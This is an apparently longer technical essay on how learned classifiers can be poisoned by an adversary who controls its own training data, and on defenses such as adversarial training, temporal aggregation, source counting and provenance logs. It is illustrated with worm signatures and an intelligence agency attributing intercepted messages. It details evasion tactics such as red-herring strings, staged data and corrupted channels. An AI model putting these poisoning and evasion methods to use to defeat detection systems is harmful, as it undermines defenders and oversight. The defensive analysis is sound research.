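How easily a sender could have staged everything depends on what it was free to change. The sender in the two-worlds proof could write anything for as long as it liked, and nobody else kept a record of what it did. Real targets have less freedom because they have business to conduct, some of their habits are hard to change, they may not have known about the collection when it began, and other people notice what they do. An agency that can establish one of these limits may get a guarantee even if the class has no honest majority.

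### What a worm can't leave out

A computer worm is a program that spreads by exploiting a flaw in the software on other computers. Defenders try to block it with a signature, a set of byte strings that appear in the worm's messages but rarely in ordinary traffic. In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that learned signatures automatically from captured copies of a worm. The worm's author had written every copy, so the adversary's share of the class was 100%.

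A worm's author can scramble most of it differently in each copy. But the worm still has to trigger the flaw it exploits, and for many flaws every working copy must contain certain strings. A signature made only of those strings catches all future working copies, whatever else the author changes.

The strings a worm needs are hard to find. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, studied a system named Polygraph, whose simplest learner builds a signature from every string that all the captured copies of a worm share. The signature blocks a message only if the message contains all of those strings. A worm's author can exploit this by adding red herrings, strings that the worm doesn't need. If every copy contains the same 400 red herrings, the signature will require all 400. The author then drops one red herring, and new copies get through until the defenders capture one and correct the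 signature. The author repeats this with each remaining red herring, so the signature catches nothing until the defenders have collected 400 copies.

A lazier author can include each red herring in each copy with probability *p*, and never has to check what the defenders have deployed. After *m* captures, about 400*p*^*m* red herrings happen to have appeared in every copy, and the signature requires them all. It therefore misses this fraction of new copies:

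1 − *p*^(400*p*^*m*)

With *p* = 0.995 and 100 captured copies, about 242 red herrings are still in the signature, and it misses 70% of new copies.

Newsome and colleagues calculated how this would affect a worm outbreak among a million vulnerable computers. They assumed that the defenders watched 1,000 internet addresses, recognised and correctly labelled every copy that arrived there, and updated everyone's signature instantly. Without red herrings, the defenders needed five copies and stopped the worm after 4,990 infections, or 0.5% of the computers. When the worm's author dropped red herrings one at a time, the worm infected 330,000 computers, or 33%. The random version infected 305,000.

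Another of Polygraph's learners withstands both tricks. It scores each message by how much more common its strings are in the worm than in ordinary traffic, and sets the alarm threshold from ordinary traffic alone. Since the worm's author doesn't write the ordinary traffic, dropping a red herring doesn't move the threshold.

The author can still defeat this learner by choosing red herrings that ordinary messages also contain. Suppose ten phrases appear together in 5% of ordinary messages, and the author puts three of them at random in each copy of the worm. The learner treats each phrase as separate evidence, so an ordinary message with all ten can score higher than the worm itself. By the formula in *Paragraph*, this happens if the worm's required strings appear together in at least four of every million ordinary messages. The defenders must then block 5% of ordinary messages or let the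 worm through, and collecting more copies of the worm doesn't help.

Newsome and colleagues thought it more promising to run the vulnerable program, let the worm attack it, and observe which parts of the message cause the damage. Red herrings don't change the result because they have no effect on the program. Newsome and colleagues also suggested training on malicious examples from a non-malicious source, which would amount to a verified set.

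An agency can similarly ask what its target has to do to get anything done. A courier has to travel, and two people who want to meet have to reach the same place at the same time, but none of them has to use a stock greeting. If the agency models only the actions its target can't avoid, the target can add any number of false habits without affecting the model.

However, worm defenders can make sure they train only on copies that broke into a computer, whereas a staged message doesn't have to accomplish anything. If the hostile sender arranges no meetings while the agency is collecting, its 1,000 messages contain no evidence of how it arranges meetings. To get the same guarantee, the agency would have to train on conduct it knows succeeded, such as the messages that preceded a delivery it observed.

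Requirements also tend to identify an activity rather than a person. All couriers travel, but so do lorry drivers and journalists, and the man at the top of SKYNET's list was a journalist. A model that relied only on requirements might find couriers but be unable to tell one from another.

### How many mistakes an adversary can force

A better learner would not have avoided the problem entirely. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved lower bounds on the mistakes an adversary can force any learner of this kind to make, even if every label is correct.

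Suppose the true signature consists of *n* required strings, and the adversary has hidden each among decoys, so that the learner has *r* equally plausible candidates for each. There are *r*^*n* possible signatures. The learner receives one message at a time, classifies it as malicious or not, and is then told whether it was right. The adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least *n* log₂ *r* mistakes. For a learner that makes random choices, the expected number of mistakes is at least half that.

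The adversary can force mistakes by attacking one required string at a time. It sends a message that contains half of the remaining candidates for that string and all the candidates for the others. Whichever way the learner guesses, some of the possible signatures make the guess wrong, and the correct answer eliminates only half of the string's remaining candidates. The learner therefore makes log₂ *r* mistakes in narrowing *r* candidates to one.

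The learner does far worse if it has to avoid one kind of mistake altogether. These are the numbers for ten required strings with 1,000 candidates each:

| Rule the learner must follow | Mistakes the adversary can force |
|---|---|
| None, deterministic learner | 100 |
| None, learner that makes random choices | 50 on average |
| Never raise a false alarm | 9,990 missed messages |
| Never miss a malicious message | about 10³⁰ false alarms |

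A learner that must avoid all false alarms has to let a message through unless a match is certain, and each miss may rule out only one candidate for one string. If it must instead catch every match, it has to flag every message that could be one, and each false alarm may rule out only one of the 10³⁰ combinations. An agency that insists on catching everything is therefore much easier to mislead than one that accepts both kinds of mistake.

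The bound is lower when the required strings rarely occur together in normal traffic. If at most half of them do, the minimum for the learner in the top row falls from 100 to about ten. This assumes that the learner adds up weighted evidence and has to be right only about malicious messages and normal traffic. A courier whose work requires a combination of movements that hardly anyone else makes would be a good subject for such a model.

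All but the last of these numbers are manageable, and an existing algorithm, Winnow, comes fairly close to the general limit. But Venkataraman and colleagues assume that the true signature stays the same and that the learner gains information from every mistake. Without such conditions, they say, the learner may never find the right answer. These conditions may not hold in the courier example, because the agency seldom discovers that it has missed a message and the courier may change how they make deliveries.

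### Signals and indices

Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with distinguishing signals from indices in a 1970 book on how states judge one another. A signal of an actor's intentions is easy to send, while an index is behaviour that is hard to fake because it requires too great a sacrifice or is too much a part of what the actor is. A promise of peace is a signal, because a state planning a war can make the same promise. Scrapping most of its tanks would be closer to an index.

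The hostile sender's greeting is a signal in this sense. The sender could use it in either of the two worlds, so the agency can't tell from it which world it is in. An index helps the agency tell them apart because a sender who was only staging would rarely or never produce it. Writing 1,000 stock greetings takes an hour or two, while making 1,000 day trips takes nearly three years.

Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, and phone records are open to this problem. A phone's movements seem to be an index of where its owner goes, but the owner can lend the phone to a cousin, who makes the journey instead. An agency therefore has to ask how much effort the target would need to fake the record, which may be much less than faking the behaviour would take.

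### When each example can move only a limited distance

Even if a target can alter every example, it may be unable to alter any of them much. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that this limit is enough for a guarantee when *s* is 100%. Their attacker leaves all labels correct and moves each example by at most a distance *ε*. The defender uses adversarial training, which had some success against the altered photographs described earlier. For each training example, the defender looks for the point within *ε* where the model does worst, and adjusts the model to do better there.

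Let *D* be the original data, *D̂* the altered data and *f* the model. Write *R*(*f*, *D*) for the model's average loss on the original data, and *R*_adv(*f*, *D̂*) for its average loss when each altered example is replaced by the worst point within *ε* of it. Then

*R*(*f*, *D*) ≤ *R*_adv(*f*, *D̂*)

If the attacker moved an example by at most *ε*, the original lies within *ε* of the altered version. The defender's search therefore included the original, so the loss there can't exceed the worst loss found. The proof doesn't depend on how many examples the attacker altered, so it doesn't require an honest majority.

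Suppose the hostile sender's plain messages are all 62 words long, the other 99 senders never write more than 50, and the hostile sender can't change any message by more than five words. It shortens every message to 57 words during collection. The agency knows about the five-word limit, so it looks for a rule that gives the right answer for any length from 52 to 62 words. The rule that attributes everything over 50 words to the hostile sender works, and it also recognises the plain 62-word messages, which the agency has never seen.

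If the other senders sometimes write 55 words, no cut-off on length can satisfy the agency, because it would have to attribute 52-word messages to the hostile sender and 55-word messages to somebody else. The inequality still holds, but its right-hand side is no longer zero, so the guarantee is weaker. The target's limit has to be small compared with the differences between people.

Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by altering every training image, changing no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. They tried six ways of choosing the alterations and measured accuracy on new, unaltered images:

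| Training method | Trained on unaltered images | Trained on altered images, six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 9.4% to 61.4% |
| Ordinary, with random noise added | 94.3% | 10.5% to 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 85.2% | 82.8% to 86.7% |
| Best adversarial variant | 87.4% | 84.2% to 89.0% |

Adversarial training undid most of the damage, but it lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points when the data was unaltered, or 7.2 points with the best variant. An agency would have to accept that loss for all 100 senders, or work out how to apply the method only to senders it distrusts.

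The guarantee also depends on choosing the right *ε*. The inequality may not hold if the defender's value is smaller than the attacker's, and it may be too loose to be useful if the defender's value is much larger. In practice, the best choice was often below the attacker's real limit. When the attacker could move each image by 0.5, on a different measure of distance, the defender did best with values between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack.

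None of the six attacks was designed to defeat adversarial training. An attacker who expects this defense can choose alterations that make the right-hand side of the inequality large, and the proof doesn't limit how large it can get. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence of how well the defense works against these six attacks than against an adversary who knows about it.

The limit doesn't have to be the same for every feature. Tao and colleagues also used images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a small photograph, where either half was enough to determine the label. Networks learned the digits, which are easier, and ignored the photographs. Replacing the digits with random ones cut accuracy to about 49%, no better than guessing between two labels. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with one limit for the whole image, and it hadn't helped. Tao and colleagues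 instead let the digit change freely and kept the photograph fixed. Accuracy with random digits then rose to between 89% and 91%, though accuracy on the normal images fell from nearly 100% to about 91%.

This is probably the version an agency could use. Analysts can sort features by how easily the hostile sender could change them, then allow unlimited changes to the greeting and the spelling but only small changes to anything they consider an index. The model then has to rely on the indices, and it has nothing to rely on if the sender could easily have changed everything in the intercepts.

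Machines are often better suited to this method than people. A radar can transmit only on frequencies that its hardware supports, so an agency that knows the hardware can set a limit on how far a rival state could have shifted its signals during an exercise. The agency can't base that limit on how little the signals have varied in the past, because the rival may have deliberately used only part of the radar's range.

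### Data from before the target knew

A target has no reason to mislead a model before it suspects that someone is collecting data. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) gives a guarantee based on when poisoning happens. It describes an attack by its earliness, which is how long before the end of collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between the first and last poisoned examples. It sets no limit on how many examples the attacker poisons in that time.

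Defenses that rely on time assume that the attacker can't set the dates on the data. A sender can choose when to write, and might delay someone else's message, but can't make a message that arrives in May look as if the agency received it in March.

In the temporal aggregation defense, the agency trains one new model each month on the latest *n* months of data, and the latest *k* models vote. An attack that began *τ* months ago can affect only the last *τ* models. With 24 models, a unanimous vote therefore holds against any attack that began within the last 11 months, or 12 if the winning label would also win a tie.

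Suppose the hostile sender wrote plainly until eight months ago, then learned about the interception and staged everything it sent. Its class share was 100% in each of the last eight months. When it now writes a plain message, the 16 older models attribute the message to the correct sender and the eight recent ones attribute it to sender 42, so the correct answer wins by 16 votes to 8. If the staging had begun 13 months ago, the wrong answer would win by 13 votes to 11.

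Training each model on several months of data makes a short attack more damaging. If each model uses 12 months, a single poisoned month reaches 12 of the 24 models, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee protection against a two-month attack.

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost, a news site, published between 2012 and 2017. The models sorted the headlines into 41 categories, and each month's headlines were used to test models trained on earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. With 24 monthly models, the vote was provably safe for a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

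Old data can also be out of date. The table shows the accuracy of single models in four categories:

| Category | Trained on the latest month | Trained on the latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |

Extra months of data helped with travel and college headlines but did a great deal of harm with world news. A person's habits could follow either pattern. An agency that relies on intercepts from before the target knew about the surveillance loses some accuracy if the target has since moved, changed jobs or bought a new phone.

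A patient adversary can remove the protection of older data altogether. Polygraph proposed using old recordings as the sample of ordinary traffic, because a worm's author could not have planted the worm's required strings there before the flaw was discovered. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that an author can plant red herrings in ordinary traffic first and write the worm later. Similarly, if a target has assumed from the start that someone is listening, there is no period of honest data to use.

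The agency also has to know when the target began to suspect. Couriers in Pakistan could have read how the agency had been looking for them once The Intercept published the SKYNET slides in 2015. But the guarantee depends on a date before which they did not know, and some may already have been careful for years.

The agency also cannot expect to learn the date of an attack from the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from NSA and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, advises operators to watch for changes in a model's performance. The agencies consider slow change more likely to be drift, the natural ageing of data, and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. A sender who adopts a false style over a year would therefore look like drift.

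Still, an agency can make staging harder to keep up. The guidance reports an estimate that vandals could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages shortly before a scheduled copy of the site. It suggests copying pages in random order, or holding edits for review, so that a vandal would have to maintain false text for longer. An intelligence agency can likewise conceal when it collects. If the sender writes plainly on one day in ten and the agency samples 30 random days, the agency has about a 4% chance of missing every plain day. To be safe, the sender has to stage every day and conduct its real business somewhere else.

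### Counting sources instead of examples

If the sender's real business leaves traces elsewhere, the agency can count sources instead of messages. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives datasets of equal size from separate sources. An adversary controls some of these sources and can replace all their data. If it controls fewer than half, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible model by collecting enough data from each source.

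Kearns and Li's bound rules this out when the learner has a single dataset. Here the learner can get around the bound because it knows which examples came from the same source.

The learner uses this information to choose which sources to train on. It measures the distance between two sources as the largest difference in error rate that any single rule has between them. It keeps a source if at least half of the other sources lie within a set distance of it, and trains on all the kept data together. Since most sources are honest, every kept source must be close to at least one honest source, so training on it can't do much harm. The learner doesn't need the number of corrupt sources as an input.

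Suppose there are *h* honest sources with *m* examples each, and a share *c* of all the sources is corrupt. For many common types of model, the error above the best possible is then of the order

1/√(*hm*) + *c*/√*m*

ignoring constants and logarithms. With five sources of 400 examples and two of them corrupt, this comes to 0.029 + 0.020, or about 0.049. A learner that used a single honest source would get 1/√400, or 0.05. Using all five is hardly more accurate than using one honest source, but the agency doesn't have to know which source is honest. If only one of the five is corrupt, the figure falls to 0.035.

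Adding more sources doesn't make up for having little data from each. If the corrupt share stays at two in five, adding sources doesn't reduce the *c*/√*m* term. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that every learner faces a limit of this kind. A hundred informants who each report three sightings may therefore be less useful than five who each report hundreds.

They also proved that the guarantee no longer holds if a learner merges the sources and then trains in any standard way. With two in five sources corrupt, some problems have a perfect solution, but such a learner's error on them is above 8% at least one time in 20, no matter how much data it collects. An agency that stores all intercepts about a person in one file, without recording how it obtained each item, discards the information the method needs.

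In partition aggregation, the agency can also put all messages from one source into the same partition instead of scattering them by hash, so that the source controls only one vote however much it writes. Temporal aggregation with *n* = 1 works this way, with months in place of sources.

A certificate then counts corrupt sources instead of poisoned messages. When all five models agree, the certificate is 2, so two corrupt sources could not have changed the answer. But each source has to contain examples of the hostile sender, or its model can't vote for that label. A three-to-two vote has a certificate of zero, since changing one vote would reverse it. The majority is still right if the agency knows from elsewhere that at most two sources are corrupt, and if the models trained on the three honest sources are accurate.

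### Five channels, then one

Suppose the agency wants to know how much of the hostile sender's activity takes place at night. It has five channels, and the sender controls two of them:

| Channel | Records | Activity at night | Controlled by the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1,000 | 90% | yes |
| Second account | 380 | 88% | yes |
| Neighbour's door camera | 40 | 22% | no |
| Employer's entry log | 40 | 18% | no |
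| Card payments | 40 | 20% | no |

The sender produced 1,380 of the 1,500 records, or 92% of the class. If the agency pools all the records, it will conclude that 84% of the activity is at night. Any filter that looks for outliers will tend to remove the 120 honest records.

However, the sender controls only two of the five channels, or 40%. In a simplified version of the method, the agency compares the channels' night-time figures and trusts a channel if at least two of the other four are within 30 percentage points of it. The camera, the entry log and the payments are all that close to one another, so they pass. The phone and the second account are close only to each other, so they fail. The agency therefore trusts the three honest channels and concludes that 20% of the activity is at night.

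The sender could do better with a smaller lie. If the phone and the second account both showed 45%, they would be within 30 points of all three honest channels, and the agency would trust all five. The equal-weight average would then be 30% instead of 20%. The agency can reduce this error by collecting more data from each channel, which lets it set a stricter limit without rejecting honest channels by chance.

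Suppose a colleague agrees to use the sender's entry card at night, so that the employer's log also shows 90%. The sender then controls three channels, each with two close neighbours, while the camera and the payments have one each. The agency trusts the three false channels and rejects the two accurate ones. Like the centroid filter, the method favours false data once it passes one half, but the sender had to recruit somebody to reach that point, because sending more messages from the phone would not have worked.

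Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution, but real channels such as a camera and a payment terminal don't. Many shops close at night, so payments would understate the sender's night-time activity even if nobody had interfered. If the agency sets a looser limit to allow for such differences, the sender can tell a bigger lie without exceeding it. Konstantinov and colleagues cite other work in which honest sources differ and an adversary can make any bad outcome more likely by an amount at least proportional to its share of the sources.

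The channels must also be independent. A phone company's mast records, an app's location history and a café's wireless network log all follow the same handset, so they don't count as three separate channels. If the sender lends the phone to a cousin, all three will be wrong. The agency should count the people and organisations that would have to cooperate in the deception, which in this case is only the cousin.

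If the phone is the only channel, the share of corrupt sources is either zero or 100%, and the agency can't tell which. It could divide the 1,000 records into five batches of 200, but the batches would be consistent with one another because the same sender wrote them all. The learner would accept every batch, a vote of five models would be unanimous, and the two-worlds proof would still apply.

One channel that the agency already knows has not been tampered with would be more useful than a majority. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) describes a method that uses trusted data to decide how much weight to give each of the other datasets, which is another use for a verified set. If the agency knew that nobody had tampered with the door camera, it could recognise the false entry log even when three of the five channels were corrupt.

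### What provenance records can prove

An agency can apply the limits on time and sources only if it knows when and from whom it obtained each item. Joint official guidance covers this record-keeping in detail. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends that guidance to owners of national security systems, among others, so it is relevant to intelligence agencies too.

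The NSA and its partners recommend tracing where data came from, keeping a signed log whose old entries can't be altered, using cryptographic hashes to show whether a file has changed, and digitally signing every revision. Like the provenance records Hershkovitz recommends, these measures can show when a message came and from which phone, but not whether it was honest.

The guidance similarly quotes an explanation that content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, don't by themselves allow anyone to determine whether the content is "true". But temporal aggregation needs the date, and the agency needs the source's identity to count sources. Without a reliable log, somebody inside the agency could change a staged message's date to a month before the target knew, or file it under an honest channel.

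Some of the other advice assumes that most of the data is clean. The agencies suggest adding more clean data to outnumber the poison, "provided that these poisoned examples are small in number". They also suggest combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. And they advise using only authoritative sources as far as possible, which is hard to do when the system is meant to learn about somebody who may be lying.

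The advice on data collected from the open web is closer to counting sources. For example, the agencies propose that developers trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. But the agencies also warn that anyone can buy expired web addresses that existing datasets still point to, and that an effective attack can cost as little as $60. Ten websites with the same owner should count as one source. A private message may have no second copy except on the recipient's phone, and the recipient may be helping the sender.
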